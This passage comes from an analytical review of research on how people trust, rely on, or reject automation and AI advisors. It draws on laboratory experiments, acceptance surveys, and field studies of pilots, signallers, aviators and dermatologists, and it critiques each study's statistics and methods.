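Whether people use an algorithm also depends on the alternative. People tend to give too little weight to any advice, so someone who prefers their own forecast to an algorithm's may be overconfident rather than averse to algorithms. In Logg and colleagues' experiments, the preference for algorithms weakened when people had to choose between the algorithm's estimate and their own. Dietvorst's participants were likewise more willing to bet on the model when the alternative was another person's forecasts rather than their own. National security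 professionals who regularly made forecasts gave algorithmic advice less weight than lay people did, and were less accurate as a result.

Even Logg and colleagues' participants used the algorithm too little. Its estimate of the weight of the person in the photograph was almost exactly right (the person weighed 164 pounds), yet participants moved their own estimates less than halfway toward it. "Appreciation" here means that they discounted the algorithm's advice less than advice from other people.

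People do not always stop preferring a system to a human after seeing it make errors. Logg and colleagues cite a study in which people still agreed more with an argument from an "expert system" than with the same argument from a human after the system had erred. People also differ in their starting preferences. *In Praise of Computation* reports that participants split about equally when choosing between a human and an algorithm in various settings. Many shifted toward the algorithm after learning something about it, but many others did not.

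People may sometimes reject algorithms because they want control. In a follow-up, *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, Dietvorst and colleagues found that people were more willing to use an imperfect algorithm if they could modify its forecasts, even slightly. Small adjustments are unlikely to remove most of the errors, so greater accuracy alone probably does not explain this result.

### Errors on easy tasks

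Poornima Madhavan and colleagues reported in 2006 that errors on tasks people find easy especially damage their trust in an automated aid. One reason is that these errors are easier to notice. Someone who cannot find a hidden target will not know that the aid has missed it too, but will immediately see when the aid misses an obvious one.

People may also assume that an aid that fails an easy case will do worse on hard ones, just as a student who fails an easy sum will usually fail a hard one. This assumption is less reliable for AI models, which can fail at tasks people find easy and succeed at tasks people find hard.

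Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026) tested the effect with generative AI in *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*. In their experiment, 577 American adults watched an AI tool try to draw ten diagrams from written instructions. The tool failed on one, three or five of them. The failures were on the simplest diagrams for some participants and on the most complex for others.

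Participants then bid for the chance to use the tool on new diagrams, earning 50 cents for each success. For each diagram, the researchers drew a random price, and anyone who had bid at least that much paid the price and used the tool. Under this rule, people do best by bidding what they think using the tool is worth.

The bids fell as errors increased, from 27 cents after one error to 24 after three and 21 after five. People bid an average of 23 cents after easy-task errors and 25 after hard-task errors, which was not a significant difference.

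The bids also suggest that, as errors increased, people's expectations of success fell much less overall than the success rate they had seen, which dropped from 90% to 50%. Someone who cares only about average winnings will bid 50 cents multiplied by the perceived chance of success, so a bid of 27 cents implies a 54% chance and a bid of 21 cents a 42% chance. People may have bid cautiously because they had to write the instructions themselves and might have written them badly.

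The experiment does not necessarily contradict the earlier finding. Participants learned whether each diagram was right and then saw a summary of the results, so they could notice errors on hard and easy tasks equally well. If errors on easy tasks usually do more damage because people notice them more, this procedure would remove most of the difference.

Participants rated statements about AI in general, such as "Using AI increases my productivity", before and after the task. Their ratings changed slightly less favourably after errors on easy tasks than after errors on hard tasks. This suggests that errors can change people's general attitude toward AI without measurably changing how much they will pay to use the system.

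### False alarms and misses

A warning system can fail by sounding when nothing is wrong or by staying silent when something is. Researchers call responding to an alarm "compliance" and taking no action while the alarm is silent "reliance", a narrower meaning of reliance than the usual one.

Designers can trade false alarms for misses by changing how much evidence the system needs before it sounds. Wickens, Dixon and colleagues (2005) did this in *Pilot Dependence on Imperfect Diagnostic Automation in Simulated UAV Flights*, where some people flew simulated drones with a monitor that was 60% reliable and prone to either false alarms or misses. In further drone experiments, *Automation reliability in unmanned aerial vehicle control* (2006), Dixon and Wickens linked false alarms to reduced compliance, in which people ignore the alarm or respond slowly, and misses to reduced reliance, in which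 they keep checking the equipment themselves when the alarm is silent.

False alarms are usually easier to notice than misses, which could explain some of the difference. Jackson, Sato and colleagues (2026) therefore made the two equally noticeable in *Automation error bias, trust, and dependence behaviors*, an experiment in which 68 people used a warning system to keep simulated drones from colliding. Both kinds of error lowered trust by similar amounts, so a trust rating alone would not be enough to predict how behaviour changed. People complied less with the system prone to false alarms, and relied less on the silence of the one prone to misses.

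False alarms sometimes make people rely less on a system's silence as well as on its alarms. In *Factors that affect trust and reliance on an automated aid*, a study with a simulated farm vehicle, people trusted a collision-avoidance system less when its errors were more recent.

As in the earlier alarm example, when the danger is rare, most alarms will be false even if the system is very accurate. The table compares four systems over 100,000 cases, assuming 1 case in 1,000 is a real event. For the first system, the chance that an alarm is true is 99 ÷ (99 + 999), or about 9%.

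| Real events detected | Safe cases that set off the alarm | True alarms | False alarms | Chance that an alarm is true |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 1% | 99 | 999 | 9% |
| 100% | 1% | 100 | 999 | 9% |
| 99% | 0.1% | 99 | 100 | 50% |
| 90% | 0.1% | 90 | 100 | 47% |

Detecting every event barely raises the share of alarms that are true, while cutting the false-alarm rate to 0.1% raises it to about half. But if the designer lowers the rate by making the alarm less sensitive, as in the last row, the alarm will miss ten real events instead of one.

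An operator would be right to say that the first alarm is usually wrong when it sounds, even though it gives the right signal in 99% of cases. When it stays silent, it is almost always right, with one missed event in nearly 99,000 silent cases. A single, general level of trust in the alarm cannot reflect both facts.

Low trust in an alarm does not automatically justify ignoring it. The first alarm sounds about 11 times for each real event it detects, so responding is worthwhile if catching a real event prevents harm more than 11 times as great as the burden of one response. Checking a gauge for possible fire easily passes this test, but evacuating a factory for a minor leak might not. Workers sometimes disable alarms that sound too often and then miss the true warnings.

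### Losing trust but continuing to rely

People may keep using a system they distrust if they cannot do better without it. In the experiment with blue and orange squares, people whose aid improved from 50% to 100% accuracy reported less and less trust in it, but their own accuracy rose along with the aid's. The researchers did not record reliance directly, but people were probably still following many of the aid's recommendations, since the colours were very hard to tell apart and the improvement is difficult to explain otherwise.

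The group that started with a 70% aid showed the opposite mismatch. Their trust rose, but their accuracy stayed between 80% and 85% even when the aid was perfect, so they must have rejected some correct recommendations. Short (2026) found similar under-use in *Weather Forecasting Automation Error Type, Reliability, and Transparency Affect Use*. In two experiments, 371 people decided whether to close a school for snow, using forecasts that were 70% or 90% reliable. People reported high trust in both, but tended to rely too little on highly reliable forecasts.

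Short cites evidence that trust predicts people's use of automation less well when they are busy. A busy person may keep using a system they doubt because doing the task by hand would take too long.

People may also keep relying on an AI model because they do not recognise a particular answer as wrong. Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin (2026) reviewed research on this in *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors*. Hallucinations are plausible but inaccurate responses, and an organisation-backed advisor is a system such as an airline's customer-service chatbot or a hospital's medical assistant. Blanchard and colleagues found few studies of such advisors in real use, so most of their evidence comes from related tasks such as AI-assisted search and quizzes.

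Scepticism means recognising that an answer may be wrong, verification means checking it, and reliance means letting it affect a decision. A person can be sceptical without checking, or can check without finding the error. Most of the studies measured reliance, but few measured scepticism directly. When a warning fails to reduce reliance, it is therefore often unclear whether people kept trusting the system or became sceptical but did not act on it.

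In one study in the review, interventions that directed attention to sources made people more sceptical of AI in general but did not reduce the influence of specific AI-generated misinformation. In another study, warning medical students that ChatGPT can make mistakes did not change how often they took its diagnostic advice.

These results fit the earlier distinction between trusting a system less and judging its answers better. A general warning gives people a reason to doubt every answer but does not identify the wrong ones, and checking everything removes much of the benefit of using the system. More specific information seems to work better. In one set of experiments that Blanchard and colleagues describe, telling people where an AI system tends to fail helped them detect its errors and rely on it more appropriately in three kinds of task. Citing sources also tended to reduce reliance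 on wrong answers, probably because the answers became easier to check, whereas explanations alone could increase reliance on both right and wrong answers.

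## Surveys on ease of use, attitude and the intention to use or reject

People can come to dislike a system that makes no errors if it is awkward to use. Suppose a program forecasts demand better than any of a purchasing manager's colleagues, but the manager has to retype the stock figures on four screens to get a forecast. The manager may grow to dislike the program without ever seeing it fail.

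Researchers have mostly studied this with surveys. They ask people how useful and easy to use a system is, how they feel about it and whether they intend to use it, then test whether the answers are related in the way a theory predicts.

### The technology acceptance model

Many of these surveys draw on the technology acceptance model, which Davis (1985), in *A Technology Acceptance Model for Empirically Testing New End-User Information Systems*, proposed to explain how a system's characteristics affect whether people accept it. Like Lee and See's later model of trust, it runs from beliefs to attitude, intention and behaviour:

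1. A system's features shape its perceived ease of use, which is how little effort a person thinks it takes.
2. Perceived ease of use raises perceived usefulness, which is how much the person thinks the system improves their work.
3. Both beliefs shape the person's attitude toward using the system.
4. Attitude shapes the intention to use it. Usefulness also affects intention directly, because people may plan to use a program they dislike if it helps them do their job.
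5. Intention leads to use.

To illustrate the second step, suppose the forecasting program saves the manager ten minutes of calculation but takes eight minutes to set up, so it saves two minutes overall. Cutting the set-up time to four minutes triples the saving to six minutes, although the forecasts are no more accurate.

"Attitude" in this model means a person's evaluation of using one system, not their view of automation in general, so evidence for the model does not show that a hard-to-use program turns people against automation as a whole. In Muir and Moray's simulated plant, operators' distrust of one automatic component did not spread to independent components.

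Davis, Bagozzi and Warshaw (1989), in *User Acceptance of Computer Technology*, followed 107 people for 14 weeks after a one-hour introduction to a computer system. People's intentions to use the system after that hour correlated .35 with their use of it 14 weeks later. Their intentions at the end of the 14 weeks correlated .63 with use. By the formula used earlier for the health-advice questionnaires, someone with above-median intentions after the first hour had about a 61% chance of above-median use, compared with about 72% for someone with above-median intentions at the end.

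The lower figure, .35, is the better guide to whether intentions predict later behaviour, because by the end people had been using the system for weeks and had an obvious reason to say they would continue. With 107 people, its 95% interval runs from about .17 to .51.

Usefulness explained more than half of the variation in intentions at the end of the 14 weeks, whereas ease of use had a small direct effect that faded over time. Beliefs about usefulness and ease of use affected intentions only partly through attitudes. Difficulty of use may therefore matter most to newcomers, and people who find a system useful may intend to use it even if they don't much like it.

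Later research often left out both attitude and observed behaviour. Yousafzai, Foxall and Pallister (2007), in *Technology acceptance*, pooled studies of the model and found that most of them neglected attitude and related intention to how much people said they used a system. *Empirical Evaluation of the Revised Technology Acceptance Model* describes an exception, in which the researcher measured people's use of an e-mail system instead of asking them about it.

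### Cognitive overhead

People may also avoid a system they don't dislike because it is awkward to use. Parasuraman and Riley described cognitive overhead, the effort of deciding whether and how to use an aid, which can deter people from using one that would help them.

Kirlik (1993), in *Modeling strategic behavior in human-automation interaction*, studied aids such as autopilots, which an operator can switch on to hand over a task. These aids remove one task but add the work of programming, engaging and disengaging them. Kirlik modelled how an operator's best strategy depends on three features of the aid and three of the situation, and argued that leaving the aid off is sometimes best.

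Suppose engaging and disengaging an aid takes 40 seconds in total, and the aid saves the operator 12 seconds of work for every minute it runs. The aid has to run for 200 seconds to make up for those 40 seconds. If the operator has to take over every three minutes, using the aid wastes time, so leaving it off is not disuse. If the operator has to take over only every ten minutes, each use saves a net 80 seconds.

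Using the aid also involves cognitive overhead. Each time, the operator has to judge how long the aid is likely to run, which takes effort even if the operator then decides against using it. An operator who tires of making this judgment may stop considering the aid altogether and miss the occasions when it would help most.

The same effort can also cause over-reliance. Dzindolet and colleagues point out that when switching takes a lot of effort, people are less likely to change from the way they started. This may lead to disuse if they began by hand, but if the automation was already on, they may leave it on when they should take over.

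Researchers using a survey could easily mistake the effect of an aid's inconvenience for the effect of an attitude. Operators who leave an aid off because it takes too long to engage will probably call it hard to use, rate it unfavourably and say that they do not intend to use it. Their answers would be correlated even if dislike had no effect on what they did.

### From ease and accuracy to trust

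*Psychological determinants of trust and reliance on automated decision-support systems* (Rehman, 2026) combined the acceptance model with research on trust. The participants were 345 university-educated adults with experience of systems that give recommendations or help with tasks. In an online questionnaire, they rated their agreement with statements about such systems from 1 to 5.

Rehman distinguished between effort expectancy (how easy people expect a system to be) and performance expectancy (how much they expect it to help). "Affective trust" meant emotional confidence in the system and a positive feeling about it, similar to what the luggage-screening researchers called liking.

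Rehman analysed the answers with a structural equation model, which estimates a chain of relations together. The table gives the standardised coefficients.

| Rating | Rating it predicts | Coefficient |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy and timeliness | Reliability | .53 |
| Accuracy and timeliness | Responsiveness | .49 |
| Ease of use | Effort expectancy | .61 |
| Ease of use | Performance expectancy | .64 |
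| Reliability | Affective trust | .32 |
| Responsiveness | Affective trust | .28 |
| Effort expectancy | Affective trust | .19 |
| Performance expectancy | Affective trust | .41 |
| Affective trust | Reliance intention | .71 |

Multiplying the coefficients along each route and adding the results gives the total relation between ease of use and reliance intention: (.61 × .19 + .64 × .41) × .71 = .27. The same calculation for accuracy and timeliness gives .22. If the model is right, ease of use matters at least as much as accuracy. About 70% of the relation between ease of use and trust is mediated by performance expectancy. This is consistent with the acceptance model, which predicts that people who find a system easy to use also expect it to help them more.

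The last coefficient, .71, probably overstates the role of trust. It equals the plain correlation between the trust and intention ratings, because the main model includes no other direct influence on intention. In a follow-up analysis, Rehman found that reliability, responsiveness and both expectancies were also directly related to intention. Rehman's published correlations imply a coefficient of about .42 for trust in a model that uses all five ratings to predict intention.

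Some of the remaining relation may come from overlap between the questions about trust and those about reliance intention. Rehman calculated an index of this overlap and got .84, just under the recommended limit of .85.

People also tend to answer consistently within one questionnaire, whatever the questions are about. Rehman ran two statistical checks for this tendency and concluded that it was unlikely to have distorted the results. In one check, a single factor accounted for 32% of the variation in all the answers, below the usual limit of 50%. This result rules out only a very strong bias, because a general tendency to answer favourably could raise every correlation without accounting for half of the variation.

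The survey also can't establish which rating affects which. Suppose ease of use affects trust with a coefficient of .5, trust affects intention with a coefficient of .7, and nothing else connects them. Ease of use and intention will then correlate at .5 × .7 = .35. If the order is reversed, so that people who plan to keep using a system come to trust it and then judge it easier to use, coefficients of .7 and .5 produce the same correlations among the three ratings.

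Real differences between systems could also produce this pattern. Rehman asked about decision-support systems in general, so participants may have had different ones in mind. Someone whose employer had bought a good system could truthfully rate it as easier to use, more accurate and more trustworthy than someone with a bad system would rate theirs. The survey also excluded people without experience of such systems, so it probably missed many of the people whose behaviour a theory of rejection most needs to explain, those who had tried a system, found it awkward and given up.

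### Changing the interface but not the information

To test whether ease of use causes favourable attitudes, researchers would have to give people the same information through an easy or an awkward interface. *Neither Replacement nor Panacea* (Figliè, Caputo and colleagues, 2026) came close to this. In the study, 134 managers from manufacturing and related industries solved three increasingly complex problems using the same simulated factory data. Some used a dashboard of charts and filters, while others questioned a chatbot based on GPT-4o, a 2024 model from OpenAI. The researchers assigned people partly at random, balancing the groups for data skills and familiarity with the two kinds of interface.

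Managers reported a lower workload with the chatbot than with the dashboard, by 1.10 points on the researchers' statistical scale. The difference shrank from 1.74 points on the simplest problem to 0.78 on the hardest. Managers also solved the simplest problem faster with the chatbot, in 81 seconds instead of 118, but were not clearly faster with it on the other two. Overall accuracy was similar, at 76% with the chatbot and 73% with the dashboard.

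Yet managers were no more willing to rely on the chatbot alone than on the dashboard alone. After each problem, they rated how likely they would be to act solely on the information they had received. Ratings were 0.16 points higher for the dashboard (95% interval from 0.24 points in favour of the chatbot to 0.56 points in favour of the dashboard). Any advantage for the chatbot was therefore probably much smaller than the difference in workload, which the researchers estimated on a similar scale. But managers were more willing to rely on the chatbot's information if they could first verify it with another analytical tool.

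One explanation is that the chatbot took less effort but made the evidence harder to inspect, because a chatbot gives answers one at a time while a dashboard keeps the underlying figures in view. The lower effort could have made people more willing to rely on the chatbot, and the difficulty of inspecting the evidence could have made them less willing, so that the two effects cancelled out. The experiment therefore counts against the idea that an easier interface is enough to increase people's intention to rely on it, but it does not isolate the effect of ease. Figliè and colleagues did not measure attitudes or whether managers would choose the same interface again.

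Drzakowski's luggage-screening experiment is another partial test. The detector that came on automatically spared students the effort of deciding whether to consult it, and they liked it more. But that may be because they used it more.

For a cleaner test, researchers could give all participants the same chatbot but make half of them retype data before each question. They could then measure attitudes toward that chatbot and toward AI in general, and record how often each group kept using the chatbot when an alternative was available.

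### Pooled studies of acceptance and resistance

Combining surveys gives a more precise estimate of how people's answers are related. *The Role of Trust and Attitudes In the Acceptance of Artificial Intelligence* (Samaniego Cho, Hainselin and colleagues, 2026) pooled 40 studies and found that perceived usefulness and expected performance were related to acceptance indirectly, through trust and attitudes, which predicted people's intention to use AI.

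This gives attitudes a larger role than Davis and colleagues did in 1989, when they found that attitudes only partly explained how beliefs affect intentions. People may need trust more when they judge AI than when they judge an ordinary office program, because they can usually see whether the program has done what they wanted but often can't tell how good an AI's answers are. But pooling does not solve the original surveys' problems. If people's answers correlate because they come from the same questionnaire, combining 40 such surveys will give a more precise estimate of that correlation without removing it.

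People who expect a machine to perform well may still not rely on it. In the soldier-spotting studies by Dzindolet and colleagues, students predicted that an automated detector would make about 14 errors on 200 slides, compared with 46 for a human helper. Yet most of those who learned that the detector was far more accurate still based their reward on their own decisions. When participants in one of the experiments explained their choices, only 23% said that they trusted the detector less than themselves. Others felt that they ought to earn the reward by their own work, a reason that a survey about trust and expected performance would not reveal.

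*Dark Side of Artificial Intelligence*, a meta-analysis of why people reject AI in consumer services, combined 302 effect sizes from 30 studies with 109,758 participants. It compared how strongly five perceived risks were related to distrust: poor performance, social disruption, emotionally inappropriate responses, threats to privacy and security, and ethical problems. Privacy and security risks and ethical risks predicted distrust most strongly, and distrust in turn predicted resistance to AI.

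Social and emotional risks mattered more in developing economies and collectivist cultures, while ethical concerns mattered more in regions where digital technology was well established. The number of effects makes the evidence look more extensive than it is, because there are about ten effects per study and many probably come from the same participants or from closely related questions.

If privacy and ethics are the main reasons for distrust, making a system easier to use or more accurate may not persuade people to use it. Their refusal is not necessarily a mistake, because someone may correctly judge that an accurate service is not worth the personal data it collects. Refusing such a service is not disuse by Dzindolet and colleagues' standard, which weighs losses against gains.

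Still, many people who worry about privacy use the technology anyway. In Ipsos' *The Automation Divide* (2017), a report on two US surveys, 70% of 2,982 adults considered data security a concern. This concern was common among people who liked automation and used it widely, and also among those who disliked it and used it less.

### Rising use and low trust

Across the technologies Ipsos asked about in 2017, use, familiarity and liking generally went together. Ipsos concluded that using automation makes people more familiar with it and more favourable toward it, but people may also use a technology because they already like it.

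Automated telephone menus were an exception. People found them irritating, but 63% of adults used them, presumably because companies gave them little choice. Ipsos suggested that some people who disliked automation might also need online shopping and banking, especially in rural areas with few shops and bank branches.

Since then, AI use has grown without a matching rise in favourable attitudes. The Pew Research Center found that the share of US adults who had used ChatGPT rose from 18% in 2023 to 34% in 2025. Over the same period, the share who were more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI in daily life hardly changed, from 52% to 50%. Gallup found that the share of US employees who used AI at work at least a few times a year rose from 21% in 2023 to 40% in 2025.

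In some surveys, trust fell as use rose. *Trust, attitudes and use of artificial intelligence* (2025) reports a survey of more than 48,000 people in 47 countries by University of Melbourne researchers working with the accounting firm KPMG. Although 66% of respondents used AI regularly, only 46% were willing to trust it. In the 17 countries the team also surveyed in 2022, people had become less trusting and more worried.

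Software developers showed a similar pattern in the annual survey by Stack Overflow, a website where programmers answer each other's questions. Between 2024 and 2025, the share who used or planned to use AI tools rose from 76% to 84%, while the share who trusted the accuracy of the tools' output fell from 43% to 33%.

These totals show that many people use AI without trusting it. In the Melbourne and KPMG survey, the share of people who used AI regularly was 20 percentage points higher than the share willing to trust it, so at least 20% of people used it regularly without being willing to trust it.

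But the totals do not show whether people who trust AI are more likely to use it. The table shows two ways 100 people could produce the same totals of 66 users and 46 people willing to trust AI.

| | Trust strongly related to use | Trust unrelated to use |
|---|---|---|
| Use AI and trust it | 46 | 30 |
| Use AI but do not trust it | 20 | 36 |
| Trust AI but do not use it | 0 | 16 |
| Neither use nor trust AI | 34 | 18 |

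In the first case, everyone who trusts AI uses it, compared with 37% of those who do not trust it. In the second, about two-thirds of each group use it. Researchers would have to compare each person's answers to the two questions to find out which case is closer to the truth.

Trends in the totals can also mislead because new people start using AI between surveys. Suppose 40 of 100 developers use an AI tool and 32 of them (80%) trust it. A year later, 30 more developers have started using it, perhaps because their employers asked them to, and only 9 of these trust it. Now only 41 of the 70 users (59%) trust the tool, although no one has changed their mind. To find out whether experience with AI lowers trust, researchers would have to survey the same people repeatedly.

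People who distrust AI can still use it wisely. A developer, for example, can test an AI model's code and keep the parts that work. But some people with doubts may not check the output. In the Melbourne and KPMG survey, about two-thirds of employees who used AI at work said they had relied on its output without evaluating its accuracy.

Using AI often also doesn't necessarily mean accepting more of its wrong advice. In the science-question experiment by Srinivasan and Thomason, the over-reliance rate was 30% among people who used AI at least once a week and 29% among those who used it about once a month. People who regularly used AI to check facts had almost the same over-reliance rate as those who did so occasionally. The regular fact-checkers rejected more of the AI's correct answers, with an under-reliance rate of 47% compared with 39%, but this difference could be due to chance in such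 a small experiment.

Another problem with surveys of workers is that employees may not be free to refuse a system. Yousafzai and colleagues asked whether the acceptance model holds equally well when use is mandatory. If an employer requires staff to use an AI model, even those who hate it may truthfully say they intend to use it. Attitude will then seem to have little effect on use, though it may still affect how carefully people check the output or how often they work around the system. Workers do reject some systems as hard to use, but a yes-or-no question about use will not detect someone who opens the required program and ignores its advice.

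People with more say over their work may also view automation more favourably. Ipsos found that employees who made decisions in their jobs were much more likely than others to say that automation had benefited their work. Among those who did not make decisions, 54% considered job loss the biggest drawback of workplace automation, compared with 40% of decision-makers. Choosing one's own tools might explain part of the difference, but so might seniority, pay or job security.

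Researchers can deal with some of these problems by combining questionnaires with records of what people do. Asking about trust during a task does not seem to change behaviour much. Srinivasan and Thomason compared people who rated their trust in the AI with people who did not. The two groups' final answers were about equally accurate (62% and 60%), and their over-reliance rates were similar (35% and 37%).

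## Studies of pilots, rail signallers and clinicians

Most participants in the laboratory experiments had used the system for less than an hour and risked little by ignoring it. Pilots, railway signallers and doctors may work with the same automation for years, and their mistakes can kill people. Their attitudes are based on far more experience, but employers and colleagues can limit how freely they act on those attitudes.

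### Pilots' attitudes and their hours with automation

In *Pilot Attitudes Toward Automation*, Hutchins, Holder and Hayward describe a survey of Boeing 757 and 767 pilots at a large US airline in the autumn of 1998. These aircraft have a computer that can guide a flight from shortly after take-off until after landing. The airline put 2,909 questionnaires in pilots' mailboxes, and 562 pilots sent back usable replies.

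The pilots rated 16 statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). They generally liked the automation, and they agreed most strongly that it helped them do their job (average 3.84). But many said that the aircraft still surprised them. The table paraphrases some of the statements.

| Statement | Average rating | Pilots with more hours in automated aircraft agreed |
|---|---|---|
| I always know which mode the autopilot is in | 3.72 | More |
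| Some things about the aircraft still surprise me | 3.37 | Less |
| Setting up the automation can take longer than flying by hand | 3.17 | Less |
| I make fewer errors with automation | 3.02 | More |
| Automation does not reduce workload, because there is more to monitor | 2.69 | Less |
| I feel like a button pusher | 2.67 | Less |
| It is easier to miss an assigned altitude in an automated aircraft | 2.27 | Less |

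These answers barely varied with a pilot's home base or with whether the pilot had trained in the military or as a civilian. Captains and first officers differed clearly on only three of the 16 statements, and the captains' greater flying hours might explain those differences.

Hours in automated aircraft predicted attitudes more consistently, and pilots with more of these hours tended to view automation more favourably. However, pilots with more total flying hours were more likely to say that automation made it easier to miss an altitude and did not reduce workload.

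This does not show that experience improved anyone's attitude, because pilots who disliked automation may have moved to other aircraft. The relation may also be weak, since with about 550 pilots a correlation of only .11 would pass the significance test Hutchins and colleagues used.

A comparison with an earlier survey also suggests that experience has a modest effect on attitudes. Most of the 16 statements came from a 1989 study by Earl Wiener, which surveyed pilots at another airline. The 1998 pilots had more than twice as much experience of the 757 as Wiener's pilots, but their attitudes were only slightly more favourable.

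Some pilots seemed to think the automation worked well without knowing why, and in interviews they sometimes called it "magic". This outlook was less common among pilots with more hours flying with automation. It could lead to over-reliance, because a pilot who does not know how a system works will find it harder to recognise when it is about to do the wrong thing.

The survey did not measure what pilots did in the cockpit. Pilots generally agreed that they always checked the display that shows the autopilot's mode, but some may have said so because it was the approved answer. Several who admitted that they did not always check it wrote in the margin that they knew they should.

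### Signallers who intervene and signallers who don't

Balfe, Sharples and Wilson (2018), in *Understanding Is Key*, compared railway signallers' trust in automation with what they did at work. They observed 21 British signallers, three of them twice, in 90-minute sessions at four control centres. All had at least five years' experience with Automated Route Setting, a system that sets each train's route from the timetable and determines which late trains go first.

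Signallers can use this system selectively by disabling it on one stretch of track or by setting a route themselves before it does. Only one signaller in the study chose not to use it at all.

An observer recorded each signaller's activity every five seconds. On average, signallers spent 48% of their time monitoring, 9% intervening and 22% on things unrelated to signalling, such as chatting or making tea. But time spent intervening ranged from 1% to 19%, and time spent monitoring from 16% to 73%, even though signallers at the same workstation handled almost identical traffic.

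After the session, the signallers rated 19 statements about the system. Balfe and colleagues compared those who had intervened least with those who had intervened most, relative to others at the same workstation. The signallers who intervened less were more likely to agree with "I trust ARS" and reported a better understanding of how the system worked and why it made its decisions. The two groups did not differ significantly in their ratings of its competence or in their personal preference for using it. In Drzakowski's luggage-screening task, by contrast, liking was the best predictor of use.

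Balfe and colleagues concluded that understanding may matter more than reliability or competence in real safety-critical work. But competence may have failed to distinguish the groups because signallers largely agreed about it. They all said the system performed well in normal running, and they rated it poorly during disruption. This shared view can't explain why some signallers intervene more than others, though it may explain why nearly all of them leave the system on.

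The comparison is also small, with eight signallers who intervened little and five who intervened a lot. The researchers tested 19 statements against three kinds of activity. About three of those 57 tests would be significant by chance alone. Nine were significant, so the pattern is probably not all due to chance, though any single result could be.

In one of those results, signallers who intervened less were more likely to agree that the system "gives explicit information on its intended actions", although it does not show them which route it will set next. This suggests that some signallers' answers reflected a general feeling about the system, which may also have raised their ratings of how well they understood it.

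Intervening less could also improve understanding, because signallers who wait see what the system does. After five or more years, the loop that Lee and See described could have produced large differences between people who started with similar attitudes.

Balfe and colleagues attributed the differences in behaviour mainly to the individual signaller. However, one signaller they observed twice at the same workstation, with trains running smoothly both times, intervened far more on one day than on the other, which a stable attitude cannot explain. The researchers acknowledge that their method documents what people do but not why they do it.

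These studies also describe interventions as disuse, but an intervention is disuse only if the system would have done as well without it. An experienced signaller who steps in before the system delays an express train is using it sensibly.

### Army aviators in a simulator

In a simulator, researchers can control the automation's reliability and record every use of it. In *The Relationship Between Trust, Control, and Automation Reliance in High-Demand Aviation Tasks* (2025), Ranes, Vogl and Atchley did this with 17 US Army aviators who averaged about 2,200 flying hours. In four sessions of about five minutes each, the aviators tracked a target, managed resources, monitored systems and handled communications at the same time.

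The aviators could switch on automation for any of the four tasks at any time, and a prompt suggested it when their performance slipped. The automation was 70% reliable in half the sessions and 90% reliable in the others. The aviators completed a propensity-to-trust questionnaire at the start and Jian and colleagues' trust scale after each session.

Aviators with a higher propensity to trust technology reported more trust in this automation. But neither this propensity nor their reported trust significantly predicted how long they left it on, whether they switched it on unprompted, or whether they followed the prompts.

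How often aviators handed over a task unprompted depended strongly on the task. The 17 aviators each had four sessions, which gave 68 opportunities to hand over each task. They handed over resource management unprompted in 59 of these and tracking in 51, but communications in only 25 and system monitoring in 24. Resource management and tracking need continual adjustment, so automating them may save more effort. Aviators were also more likely to follow a prompt when they reported a higher workload.

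Using the automation was associated with better performance, but the aviators used it about equally whether it was 70% or 90% reliable. Five minutes may have been too short for them to notice the difference, or they may have been too busy to care.

Ranes and colleagues describe a gap between beliefs and behaviour, but 17 people are too few to show that the two are unrelated. If propensity to trust and use correlated at .4, a study this small would fail to detect the correlation about two times in three. The result is stronger evidence that task and workload matter a great deal than that trust doesn't matter.

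### Dermatologists who rarely changed their minds

A larger study of professionals did find a relation between trust and reliance. *Psychological Factors Influencing Appropriate Reliance on AI-enabled Clinical Decision Support Systems* (Küper, Lodde and colleagues, 2025) reports a web experiment with 223 dermatologists. Each dermatologist rated 24 images of skin lesions on a scale from definitely benign to definitely malignant, saw an AI's rating and could then revise their own. The AI rated 19 of the 24 images correctly, and the researchers told participants it was about 80% accurate.

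| First answer | AI's advice | Cases | Final answer correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 2,853 | 2,847 (99.8%) |
| Right | Wrong | 569 | 487 (86%) |
| Wrong | Right | 1,384 | 139 (10%) |
| Wrong | Wrong | 546 | 3 (0.5%) |

The dermatologists got 63.9% of the images right on their own and 64.9% with the AI. They would have got 79% right if they had always followed the AI. Their main problem was under-reliance. When they were wrong and the AI was right, they corrected their answer only 10% of the time.

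The dermatologists also gave up a correct answer in 14% of the cases where the AI was wrong, so bad advice seems to have persuaded them more than good advice. The scoring may explain this. Küper and colleagues used a scale from 0 to 100 and counted ratings near the middle as wrong for both benign and malignant lesions. For a malignant lesion, lowering a correct rating from 65 to 58 therefore counted as losing a right answer, but raising a wrong rating from 30 to 58 did not count as gaining one. The dermatologists gave slightly more weight to correct advice than to incorrect advice when measured by how far they moved their ratings.

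Participants who trusted the AI more corrected more of their own errors when it was right but kept fewer of their correct answers when it was wrong. Küper and colleagues report that trust explained 24% of the variation in the first measure and 21% in the second, but their test statistics imply only about 6% and 4%. The published figures are close to the correlations, .24 and −.21, so the researchers probably forgot to square them.

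People with a higher propensity to trust technology tended to trust the AI more, and those who trusted it more tended to rely on it more. Through this link, each extra point on the five-point propensity scale was associated with about 2.4 percentage points more weight on the AI's advice, 2.5 points more errors corrected and 3 points more correct answers abandoned. The relation between general attitude and behaviour was thus small, and it held for both good and bad advice.

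Dermatologists with more years of experience trusted and relied on the AI less, but their gains in accuracy from it did not differ significantly from those of their junior colleagues. Interest in technology, a feeling of being in control of it and enjoyment of difficult thinking predicted neither trust nor reliance.

These results are compatible with those from the Army aviators. If trust and reliance correlated at .24, as they did here, a study of 17 people would detect the correlation only about 15% of the time.

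The participants rated their trust in the AI after using it, as in several earlier experiments, so the ratings may partly reflect how often they had agreed with it. They also had no patients in front of them. In a clinic, a dermatologist could examine the lesion, order a biopsy or ask a colleague, and would be responsible for a missed cancer.

### Refusal and lost control

In all these studies, people could use the automation without giving up much authority, but workers sometimes refuse a system because they think it takes their authority away. *Psychological and Organizational Implications of Computer-Mediated Work* (Zuboff, 1981) describes a bank that installed a program to do routine credit calculations for 20 analysts. The bank's technologists thought it would free the analysts from the most mechanical part of their job. After six months, none of the analysts had used it, and one asked,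 "Why should I let it do my thinking for me?"

Errors or awkwardness in the program probably don't explain this refusal, because the analysts had experienced neither. They saw the calculations as part of the judgment that made them professionals. A more accurate or convenient program might have met more resistance, because it would have replaced more of that judgment.

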